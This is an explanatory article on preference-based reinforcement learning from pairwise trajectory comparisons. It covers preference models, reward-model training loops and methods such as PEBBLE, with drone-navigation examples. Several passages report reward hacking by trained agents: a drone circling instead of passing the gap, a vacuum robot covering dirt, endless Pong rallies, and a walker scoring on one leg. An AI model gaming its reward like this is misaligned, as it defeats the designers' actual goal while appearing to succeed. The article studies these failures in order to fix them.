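# Preference-based reinforcement learning from pairwise judgements of trajectories, and its use in drone navigation

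## Why learn from comparisons instead of writing a reward function

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a drone's flight controller, from judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. These judgements replace the numerical reward that a programmer writes by hand in ordinary reinforcement learning. A person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one in each, dozens to thousands of times, and an algorithm uses these choices to train the agent. Companies that build chatbots use the same idea, with written answers instead of clips.

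### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent receives an observation (for a drone, a camera image or an estimate of its position, velocity and tilt) and takes an action, such as setting the thrust of each of its four motors. The world changes, the agent receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats, often many times a second. The policy is the rule that chooses the action, and is now usually a neural network. For each observation, it normally assigns a probability to every available action, and the agent draws one at random according to those probabilities. The sequence of observations and actions in a complete run is called a trajectory. Many papers use "state" instead of "observation", on the assumption that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation.

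The goal enters through the reward, a number $r_t$ that the designer's function computes at every step $t$. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives the return,

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training is a search for the policy with the highest average return. If the designer wanted something and left it out of $r$, it has no influence on the result.

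Policy-gradient methods carry out this search by letting the policy act, then adjusting the network's weights so that actions that led to a high return become more probable. Almost any action does well from an easy starting position, so the usual measure is the advantage $A_t$, which is how much better an action was than the policy's average action in the same state. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

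Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2017, adds a brake. For each recorded action it computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the new policy's probability to the old policy's, and it maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if the old policy chose an action with probability 0.30 and the action turned out well, raising its probability above 0.36 does not increase the objective any further. The limit exists because the advantage estimates come from runs under the old policy and become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it. After a few such updates, the agent collects new runs and repeats the process.

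### A drone, a gap and a plausible reward

Suppose a drone has to fly smoothly through a gap in a wall, starting 10 metres away. A first attempt at a reward might be the drone's speed in metres per second minus its distance to the gap in metres, computed ten times a second, to encourage it to fly fast and get close to the gap.

A drone that flies straight through the gap at a steady 5 m/s, as the designer intended, reaches it after two seconds. If the run ends there, its undiscounted return is −5. Another drone flies at the same speed to within 2 metres of the gap and then circles at that distance until a ten-second time limit. It receives a reward of 5 − 2 = 3 every tenth of a second on the circle, and its return is about 230. An algorithm that maximises return will therefore favour circling. If the run continues beyond the wall, the first drone does even worse, because it gets further from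 the gap at every step and finishes with a return near −1,200.

The designer can fix this with a bonus for passing through, but the bonus has to exceed about 240 to beat circling in a ten-second run and about 540 in a twenty-second one, so the value of success depends, oddly, on the length of the run. An experienced engineer would instead drop the speed term and reward the number of metres by which the distance shrank at each step. This stops the circling because gains and losses cancel around a loop. But the reward still leaves out smoothness, so the designer adds a penalty on abrupt changes of acceleration. If the penalty is too light, the drone lurches through the gap, and if it is too heavy, the drone hovers at the start, where staying still incurs no penalty. The practical way to find a weight in between is to train several policies and watch them fly. The designer is then already comparing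 flights by eye and translating those judgements into weights by hand.

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four such problems. One is reward hacking, which is what the circling drone does. The survey's example is a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, so it covers the dirt up. Another is reward shaping, which means adding terms that guide the agent towards the goal. This is hard because the same numbers then have to define the task and guide the agent towards completing it. A third is balancing objectives such as speed and smoothness when nobody knows in advance how much of one to give up for the other. The last is setting a reward for events that must never happen, such as a crash. An infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to make up a finite one.

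The numbers in a reward function can be arbitrary. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) discusses an earlier study of cancer treatment that scored a patient's death at −60. It is hard to see what could justify −60 over −50 or −600, yet the learned treatment may depend on it. The paper also gives an example from football, where a corner is obviously better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but it is not obvious by how much.

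Hand-written rewards can still be a reasonable choice when a task has an obvious numerical measure. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks do, such as minimising the waiting time for a lift or maximising the distance a walking robot covers. A timed drone race is probably another. Comparisons are worth the extra effort when people can recognise good behaviour but struggle to score it.

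### What each kind of feedback requires of the person

Pairwise comparison is one of several ways to convey a goal without writing a reward function. The alternatives differ mostly in what the person must be able to do.

A demonstration requires someone who can perform the task, which for the gap means a pilot who can fly it smoothly, probably many times. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, warns that people may be unable to produce demonstrations in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as thrust. A teacher's body also usually differs from the robot's, as *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) points out, so the teacher may show a movement that the robot cannot make. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, takes all its trajectories from the expert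 and gets no feedback on new ones, so Wirth and colleagues conclude that it cannot improve on what the expert showed.

A correction is more local than a demonstration. The person watches the agent go wrong and supplies better behaviour for that stretch. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes corrections as typically covering a few steps and demonstrations as covering an entire episode. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists two forms of intervention, taking over the controls and physically moving the robot. Grabbing a drone in the air is unsafe, so correcting its path through the gap means taking over the controls just before it hits the wall, which may well be harder than piloting the whole flight. Corrections also imply a comparison, because the corrected trajectory is presumably better than the original.

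Rating a flight doesn't require the person to pilot the drone. They watch one flight and give it a number, say from 1 to 10. Keeping the scale fixed is difficult, because a 7 in the first minute should mean the same as a 7 an hour later, when the person may have seen much better flying. A rating contains more information than a comparison of two flights, but Wirth and colleagues consider it unclear whether people can convey the extra information reliably.

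The annotator watches two flights, or two short segments of flights, and picks the better one. They don't need to know how to fly a drone or score flights on a consistent scale. Akrour and colleagues require only that the expert can tell which behaviour is more able to reach the goal. The agent generated both behaviours, so it can perform both.

Comparisons provide less information than demonstrations. One choice between two clips carries at most one bit, while a single demonstrated flight contains an action for every moment of the manoeuvre. The choice also applies to the whole clip, so if the annotator prefers flight A, the algorithm still has to work out whether the approach, the passage or the exit was responsible. This is known as the temporal credit assignment problem. Annotators could instead compare smaller units, such as two possible actions at one instant. This would make the algorithm's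 job easier but the annotator's much harder, because judging whether to tilt left or right at that instant means foreseeing the rest of the flight. Wirth and colleagues consider comparing whole trajectories the least demanding option for the expert, and they found it to be the most common.

If one clip starts with the drone lined up with a gap and the other starts with it to one side, an annotator's preference may reflect the starting position more than the flying. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) avoids this by always starting both clips from the same state.

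People often assume that comparing is easier than scoring, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) points out. The researchers simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including legged locomotion and highway driving: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and two kinds of judgement about groups of similar situations. They then fitted a reward to each kind and trained agents on it. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Judgements about groups of situations generally did best, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task.

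However, no people took part. A program with access to the true reward produced the ratings and comparisons, and the demonstrations came from policies already trained on that reward. Each dataset had about 10,000 items. At ten seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person about 28 hours, but asking for 10,000 expert demonstrations through the gap would be unreasonable. The experiment is therefore evidence of how much a learner can extract from each kind of feedback, but weak evidence of how much feedback people can realistically give. The main argument for comparisons is that more people can make them than can give expert demonstrations.

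### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

One way to use the answers is to fit a reward model, a network that takes an observation and an action and outputs a reward. Training pushes the model to give the preferred clip in each pair a higher total reward than the other. PPO or a similar algorithm then maximises the return under the reward model, as it would under a hand-written reward. For the drone, a reward model trained on a few hundred judgements of flights through a gap can score any flight, including the vast majority that nobody watches.

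That is the main attraction of the approach and also its weak point, because the policy is trained to maximise the model's output, which only approximates the annotator's preferences. Where the approximation is poor, the drone may go back to circling in front of the wall, this time because the learned reward scores that behaviour highly.

Direct policy learning adjusts the policy to agree with the annotator's answers without training a reward model. For instance, the algorithm can make the actions in preferred clips more probable relative to those in rejected clips. This avoids giving the policy a separate reward to exploit, but leaves no separate model to score new flights while the annotator is away.

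The early direct methods also had drawbacks. One family ranked whole policies against each other and, according to Wirth and colleagues, needed new answers for every new pair of policies instead of reusing old ones. The method of Wilson and colleagues needs a measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to choose well when observations have many dimensions.

### From swarm robots to language models

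Much of the early motivation came from swarm robotics, where a designer may know how the swarm should behave but not what to reward in a single robot. In the 2011 method of Akrour and colleagues, the robot shows a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the algorithm fits an estimate of return to the rankings. A simulated maze robot reached its goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 without the estimate. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a rule for choosing which policy to show next, and matched the performance of inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings on two small benchmarks.

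Fürnkranz and colleagues provided a formal framework that allows for pairs nobody can rank, and trained a model to order the available actions in each state. Wilson and colleagues inferred the policy directly from short clips. On a toy problem, driving an underpowered car up a hill, 50 well-chosen queries worked as well as more than 500 random ones. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) removed the need for a model of how the environment responds to actions, and used roughly 15 to 40 comparisons per task.

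Scripted annotators gave the answers in all of these experiments, and the policies were small. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag presented a method designed for direct interaction with a human expert and tried it in simulation and on a physical e-puck, a small wheeled robot.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the reward-model approach up to deep networks and human annotators, and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI later applied it to language models, first to summarise text and then to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

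## How a judgement is turned into a probability

To learn from an annotator's choice between two clips, the algorithm needs a preference model, a formula that turns a score for each clip into the probability that a person would choose the first one. Training then adjusts the scores until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Most methods use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to clips lasting one or two seconds. Each clip's score is its predicted return $\hat R$, the undiscounted sum of the reward model's outputs over the clip. The probability that the annotator prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ is

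$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R_1-\hat R_2)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when the returns are equal and approaches 1 as the first clip's return increases relative to the second's. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve, and a gap of 1 in return corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

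The cross-entropy loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the answers:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\big].$$

The sum runs over all comparisons. The labels $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are 1 and 0 if the annotator chose the first clip, and 0 and 1 if they chose the second.

Suppose the reward model predicts a return of 3 for a clip of a drone flying cleanly through a gap and 2 for a clip of one wobbling through. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the clean flight is 0.73. If they do, the loss for this pair is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If they prefer the wobbly flight, it is −log 0.27 = 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in returns is proportional to the error in the probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the unexpected preference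 has almost three times the effect of the expected one. Because a clip's return is the unweighted sum of its step rewards, the gradient is the same for every step in the clip, and wobbling gets a low reward only after it has appeared in many rejected clips.

The formula implies that people almost never get an easy pair wrong. If the predicted returns differ by 10, one mistaken answer adds a loss of 10, enough to distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every probability between 0.05 and 0.95 and the loss on any one answer below about 3. This may not always be necessary. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, fitted the rate of random answers to human data and found that including it didn't improve the predictions at all. The logistic curve is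 also a modelling choice, and a study of acrobatic drones, covered later, uses a Gaussian preference model instead.

### Ties and "can't tell"

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the model assigns no probability to a tie. Christiano and colleagues handled ties in the loss by setting both labels to 0.5. If the predicted returns are 3 and 2, the loss for a tie is 0.81. It reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the returns are equal, so training on a tie moves the two predicted returns closer together.

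They discarded pairs that the annotator could not compare. Two equally clean flights are a tie, and the reward model should learn that they are equally good. But if both clips end before the drone reaches the wall, the annotator may have no opinion, and a tie would record a judgement the annotator never made. Knox and colleagues also excluded "can't tell" answers, though they note that one could try to extract information from them.

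Scripted annotators produce ties for a different reason. In Atari games with rare rewards, the player often scores in neither clip, so the program records a tie where a person might well see that the player is closer to scoring in one of them.

### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step adds $kc$ to the return of any clip with $k$ steps. If both clips have the same length, the added terms cancel and no probability changes. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine the overall level of the reward, however many are collected.

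Adding a constant to the reward at every step matters when episodes can end early. Suppose a drone makes ten decisions a second and receives −1 at each step until it passes through the gap, which ends the run. A two-second flight has a return of −20 and a ten-second hover has −100. Adding 2 to the reward at every step changes these returns to 20 and 100. Both reward functions predict the same preferences between one-second clips, but the second trains the drone to stay out of the gap. The problem disappears if every run lasts exactly 100 steps and the original reward is zero after the gap. The constant then adds 200 to both returns, so the quick flight still has the higher return.

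Christiano and colleagues normalised the predicted rewards to an average of zero because adding a constant to every reward would fit the comparisons equally well. They also removed all variable-length episodes, but gave a different reason. If an episode ends whenever a robot falls over, the ending gives away information about the task, and they wanted human feedback to be the only guidance. They replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. Knox and colleagues suspect that the undetermined constant is part of the reason fixed-length episodes have become common practice.

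Their own remedy is to set the reward after an episode ends to zero and to include clips that end early. A clip that ends after one step then contains the constant once and a full three-step clip contains it three times, so comparing the two clips reveals the constant. When they fitted rewards to people's answers about a small delivery game, the standard return model led to near-optimal behaviour with the early-ending clips but scored −12.7 without them, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal. The remedy assumes that annotators place no value on what happens after the end, which may be wrong if finishing frees the drone for another job.

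Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged and only affects how consistent the annotator appears to be. The relative sizes of rewards are harder to recover. Adapting an example from Knox and colleagues, suppose that a dash through a narrow gap has an even chance of winning some reward or losing 10, while holding back gives 0. An annotator who compares these outcomes and never makes a mistake will rank success above holding back and holding back above a crash, whether success is worth 9 or 11. But the dash is worth attempting at 11 and not at 9. Inconsistent answers help, because how often people choose one outcome over another indicates how much the rewards differ.

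### Three accounts of what people judge

So far, a clip's score has been the return within the clip. This is the usual assumption, but an annotator may also care about where the drone is when the clip ends, or how well it flew given where it started.

Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that an optimal policy would collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return from taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. Then

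$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Each term is the optimal policy's advantage with the sign reversed. A clip containing only optimal actions has zero regret, and each suboptimal action adds to it. The preference probability is the same logistic function as before, applied to the second clip's regret minus the first's. If the environment is deterministic, the sum simplifies to $V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - (R + V^*(s_{\text{end}}))$, where $R$ is the return within the clip.

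A third account scores a trajectory by its return plus the return expected after it ends, $R + V(s_{\text{end}})$. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) calls this the bootstrapped return and takes $V$ to be the annotator's own estimate of future return, which may be wrong. In *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), $V$ is the future return under the policy that generated the trajectory, with some allowance for the annotator's error.

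Assmus and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips that have the same average distance to a goal, one approaching it and one moving away. Suppose that a drone moves up to one metre per step, that its reward after each step is minus its distance from the goal in metres, and that it flies optimally after each clip. In one clip it flies from 5 metres away to 2, so its distances after each step are 4, 3 and 2. In the other it flies from 1 metre away to 4, so its distances are 2, 3 and 4. The table also includes a clip in which the drone hovers 2 metres away for three steps.

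| Clip | Return | Return plus future | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches, 5 m to 2 m | −9 | −10 | 0 |
| Recedes, 1 m to 4 m | −9 | −15 | 15 |
| Hovers at 2 m | −6 | −7 | 6 |

Return alone gives the approaching and receding clips an equal probability of being preferred. Taking the future into account raises the approaching clip's probability to 0.993, and using regret raises it to nearly 1. Most people would presumably also prefer the approaching clip.

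The hovering drone makes no progress, but it starts close to the goal, so it beats the approaching drone on return and on return plus future, with a probability of 0.95 in each case. The approaching drone wins on regret, with a probability above 0.99, because it flies perfectly from a worse position. An annotator who judges each drone's situation will therefore disagree with one who judges how well each drone flies.

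Some of these disagreements depend on how the experimenter chooses the clips. If both clips start in the same state, as in the experiments of Wilson and colleagues, and the environment is deterministic, regret and return plus optimal future give the same probability. If both clips also run to the end of the episode, return alone gives that probability too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this equivalence in using scripted annotators to compare whole trajectories. The paper rejects scoring short segments by return, which would have been easier for the learner, as a poor imitation of human judgement.

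Return and regret also differ when luck affects the outcome. If a gust happens to blow a badly flown drone through the gap, the flight's return includes the reward for getting through, but its regret still reflects the bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the interface.

### What people did in experiments

Knox and colleagues tested return against regret with workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The workers learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving the van. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

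Of 143 people, the researchers removed 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had preferred a collision with a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 answers. The researchers knew the true reward, so they could calculate each clip's return and regret exactly and check which predicted the answers better. They fitted only an overall scale for each model and measured the loss on held-out answers.

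| Model | Loss on people's answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing, 0.5 for every pair | 0.693 |
| Return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Separate weights for start, return and end | 0.548 |

Regret clearly did better than return, but neither predicted individual answers well. A loss of 0.573 corresponds to giving the chosen answer a probability of roughly 0.56. The predictions were poor partly because the researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. The experiment is therefore a good way to compare the two models, but a poor guide to how much the choice between them matters for ordinary pairs.

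The last row of the table comes from a model with separate weights for the value of the starting state, the return and the value of the final state. Scaled so that return has a weight of 1, the fitted weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. The weights would be 0, 1 and 0 for return alone, −1, 1 and 1 for regret, and 0, 1 and 1 for return plus future. People seem to have given where the van ended up almost as much weight as it has in regret, and where it started about half as much.

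The researchers then learned rewards from the answers. With about 180 or more answers, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 18 to 90, the regret model succeeded more often, and it matched or beat return plus future at every dataset size.

This is good evidence that people look beyond the return within a clip, at least in a simple game whose rules they have just learned. It is weaker evidence for regret in particular, and three moves on a visible grid are very different from two seconds of drone flight. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a small check from robotics, in which five volunteers compared clips with the return displayed above each one as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

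Marklund and Van Roy also cite the 2017 experiments as a sign that people anticipate future rewards, since the fitted rewards tended to credit behaviour that usually came before success. But Christiano and colleagues observed this in runs with 1,400 scripted answers, and the script counted only reward within the clip. Enduro, a driving game in the same experiments, is better evidence because human annotators tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car, even before the car was overtaken.

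If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes return, the result can still be usable. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mismatch. The two formulas have the same form, so the fitted "reward" is the optimal advantage. In the distance example, each step towards the goal would receive 0 and the three steps away from it −3, −5 and −7. A drone that maximised those numbers would still fly to the goal, provided that the fit had not added a constant to every step's value. Assuming regret when people judge by return may do more damage. Knox and colleagues found this in 100 simulated grid tasks with scripted answers.

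Another option is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery game again and showed one group each clip's return, another its regret and a third neither, with about 40 people in each group. Both displays moved the answers towards the quantity shown, although nobody had told the participants to use it. A real project couldn't do this, because it would need the reward function it is trying to learn.

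Training people to calculate return or regret themselves also worked, with ten participants in each group. When people trained on the delivery game were tested on a different game, only the training in return carried over. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the regret group also reported more trouble concentrating. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings.

### When the annotator does not know the best policy

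To judge by regret, annotators must recognise good decisions, so they need some idea of what the best policy would do. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic for annotators with less expertise. They had designed the delivery game so that bad moves were obvious but the best move usually wasn't, and regret still predicted annotators' answers better than return did. Drone flight is harder to judge, because someone who has never flown a drone may see a steep bank as the start of a crash when the drone is taking the fastest safe line through a gap.

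Marklund and Van Roy show how such a mistake can corrupt the learned reward. In their example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which the robot heads left. An algorithm that uses the real layout, and is built on the assumption that the person knows it too, can fit this choice only by placing a large reward at the left edge.

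They fit the reward and the annotator's expectations about the future as two separate functions, so the mistaken belief is captured in the expectations and doesn't distort the reward. They prove that this recovers a reward consistent with the person's goals, given preferences over all possible clips and an annotator whose beliefs about how the future unfolds are consistent, even if mistaken. The method also works if people judge by return alone. They support it with simulated choices, which cannot show whether real annotators meet those conditions.

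Assmus and colleagues require less knowledge from the annotator in a different way. The annotator only has to predict how the current policy will continue, and may learn to do this by watching the clips. This assumption seems more plausible for a novice watching a drone, but their robot experiments used scripted annotators, which compared clips using the rewards that actually followed each one.

Regret also takes a lot of computation. The values $V^*$ and $Q^*$ depend on the reward, so the best policy has to be worked out again for each new guess at the reward. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that was practical on a small grid. Contrastive preference learning, a direct method covered later, avoids this by fitting a policy to the regret model without learning a reward first.

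## Fitting a reward model and training the policy on it

As an agent learns from a reward model, it starts to behave in ways that no annotator has judged yet. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model and training the policy all at the same time. Many later methods build on this approach.

### The 2017 loop

Training begins with a policy whose network has random weights, which for a drone would mean tumbling out of the air. Annotators compare clips of this flailing first, so that the policy has some reward to learn from. In the simulated-robot experiments, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage. After that, the following steps repeat until training ends:

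1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the program records the observations and actions.
2. The program cuts segments of one to two seconds out of the recordings and chooses pairs to show, favouring those on which several reward models disagree.
3. An annotator watches both clips and answers left, right, tie or "can't tell", which takes three to five seconds on average.
4. The program refits the reward models to the answers, using the Bradley-Terry loss with its assumed 10% of random answers.
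5. It normalises the models' outputs and averages them into a single reward for each step.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the predicted return.

These steps run in parallel, so the policy doesn't have to wait for the annotator.

The reward model is an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each network trains on its own random draw from the comparisons, with some repeated and others missing, so the networks differ slightly. Because a network can easily memorise a few hundred comparisons, the researchers set aside about 37% of the comparisons for each network and adjusted a penalty on large weights until the loss on that held-out set was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss.

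Normalisation sets the overall level of the reward and also balances the networks in the ensemble. The program rescales each network's outputs separately before averaging them, because a network with outputs ten times larger than the others' would dominate the average. The final reward had a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari.

The reward therefore keeps changing while the policy trains on it. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms for this reason. They used trust region policy optimisation, a predecessor of PPO, for the robots and advantage actor-critic for Atari. Both algorithms learn from recent behaviour and then discard it, so outdated rewards don't stay in the training data.

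The rate of questions falls over time. On the robot tasks, the rate after $T$ steps was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T+2{,}000{,}000},$$

which is half the starting rate after two million steps and a quarter after six million. The policy needs a decent reward model early on, but it also needs some answers later about situations it has only just reached. In the Atari experiments, the program kept only the latest 3,000 answers to give new ones enough weight.

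The loop is still in use. *imitation*, an open-source Python library, includes a version that trains the policy with PPO. According to imitation's *Preference Comparisons* page, this version spends 10% of the comparisons on a random agent by default and then follows the same kind of falling schedule. It includes only a scripted annotator, so users who want human answers have to add a way to collect them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also used an adapted version as a baseline in 2025, with whole trajectories instead of short segments.

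### Results with human annotators

Christiano and colleagues first tested the loop on eight simulated robot tasks, such as running, hopping and balancing a pendulum, with 700 human comparisons for each. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons, though one of the researchers made them for two of the tasks. The agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, depending on the task, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers worked better. The researchers had told the contractors to favour clips in which Ant stood upright, which turned out to be good guidance.

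The contractors' instructions were specific. For a one-legged hopping robot, they had to prefer the clip in which its central joint moved further to the right, and use its height as the tiebreaker. This is close to a reward function written in English, which makes sense in an experiment that measures success against a known reward. But it also means the contractors were mostly applying the researchers' criteria rather than their own.

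The seven Atari games were harder. The contractors played each game for five minutes before judging clips of it, and 5,500 comparisons took about five hours. Their answers generally worked as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of scripted answers, and often about as well as 40% fewer. Even with scripted answers, the agent never matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human answers, it never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

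Every human-feedback curve comes from a single training run, while the scripted curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot from seed to seed, so a gap between human and scripted answers on any one task could easily be due to chance. The pattern across 15 tasks is more convincing.

The researchers also taught behaviours that had no existing reward function. The best known is a backflip by the hopping robot, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged success by watching the result.

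The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

### Comparisons collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the loop one at a time to find out which mattered, using scripted answers. In the most informative test, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part led to strange behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

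The early clips presumably contained many lost points and few winning shots, so the reward model had little chance to learn how much to reward winning. Once the agent could return every ball, its play no longer resembled anything in the comparisons. If annotators were asked for comparisons throughout training, they would see the endless rallies and could prefer clips in which the agent scored.

Using single frames instead of clips also worsened performance on the robot tasks, and the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand what was happening in a short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which this no longer took up most of the judging time.

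They also tried fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward instead of to comparisons. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely. On Atari, neither approach was consistently better.

### PEBBLE: exploring first and relabelling old experience

The first questions in the 2017 loop are about random movements, which are hard to judge and probably not very informative. The policy-gradient algorithms also discard behaviour after learning from it once, so the agent needs a great deal of new experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) addressed both problems.

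Their agent begins by exploring without any comparisons. For each state $s$ it visits, it receives the reward

$$r = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states already visited. A drone that has spent a while hovering in one corner gains little by staying there and more by going somewhere new. After 10,000 steps of this, the annotator has a more varied set of clips to compare. On a real drone this stage would need a great deal of protection, since a crash is also somewhere new.

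For the main training, Lee and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. Each stored step includes a reward from the reward model in use at the time, which can become outdated when the model changes. Suppose an early model gave a high reward for circling in front of the gap, and the annotator has since rejected several clips of circling. The new model scores circling low, but SAC would keep learning from the high rewards stored with the old flights. PEBBLE prevents this by recalculating every stored reward whenever the reward model changes, which requires no new flights or questions for the annotator.

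Lee and colleagues ran their main experiments with scripted answers. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers matched SAC trained on the true reward. A PPO version of the 2017 method fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. On a four-legged walking task, relabelling improved performance a lot, and exploration improved it further.

Robot-arm tasks took far more feedback, with budgets from 2,500 to 50,000 scripted answers. At four seconds per answer, a person would need about 55 hours to give 50,000.

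The researchers also answered comparisons themselves, for at most an hour per behaviour:

| Behaviour | Method | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot does backflips | Christiano and colleagues | 900 |
| Two-legged runner moves forward on one leg | Christiano and colleagues | 800 |
| Car keeps level with traffic in Enduro | Christiano and colleagues | about 1,300 |
| Hopping robot does a backflip | Lee and colleagues | 50 |
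| Cart swings a pole | Lee and colleagues | 50 |
| Four-legged robot waves a front leg | Lee and colleagues | 200 |
| Two-legged walker uses both legs | Lee and colleagues | 200 |

The fall from 900 to 50 for a backflip is hard to interpret because nobody scored the two backflips on a common scale and the experiments differed in more than the algorithm. The last row shows why comparisons are useful. With the benchmark's hand-written reward, the walker had achieved the maximum score by walking on one leg.

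### Dividing a clip's reward among its steps

In both PEBBLE and the 2017 method, annotators judge whole segments, so the loss constrains only the total reward of each segment. But the policy learns from the reward of each step. This mismatch is the credit-assignment problem described in the first section.

Suppose that an annotator prefers a clean flight through a gap to one that scrapes the frame. Two different reward models divide each clip's total among the approach, the passage and the exit:

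| Reward model | Clean flight | Flight that scrapes the frame |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 1 |
| B | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

Both models give totals of 3 and 1, so both assign the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88 and have the same loss. A drone trained on A learns to avoid the frame, while one trained on B gets the same reward whatever happens inside the gap. A second comparison, between flights with identical approaches but different passages through the gap, would count against B. But a few hundred comparisons leave many ambiguities like this, and which reward the network learns in those cases is more or less arbitrary.

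Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid dividing up the total when they train the policy. They first fit an advantage function $A$ to the comparisons, following the regret account of preferences. The network still outputs a number for each step, but only the sum over a segment, $A(\sigma)$, is used to train the policy. Each recorded segment gets a weight

$$w(\sigma) = e^{A(\sigma)/\lambda},$$

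and the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions by maximising

$$\sum_{\sigma} w(\sigma) \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

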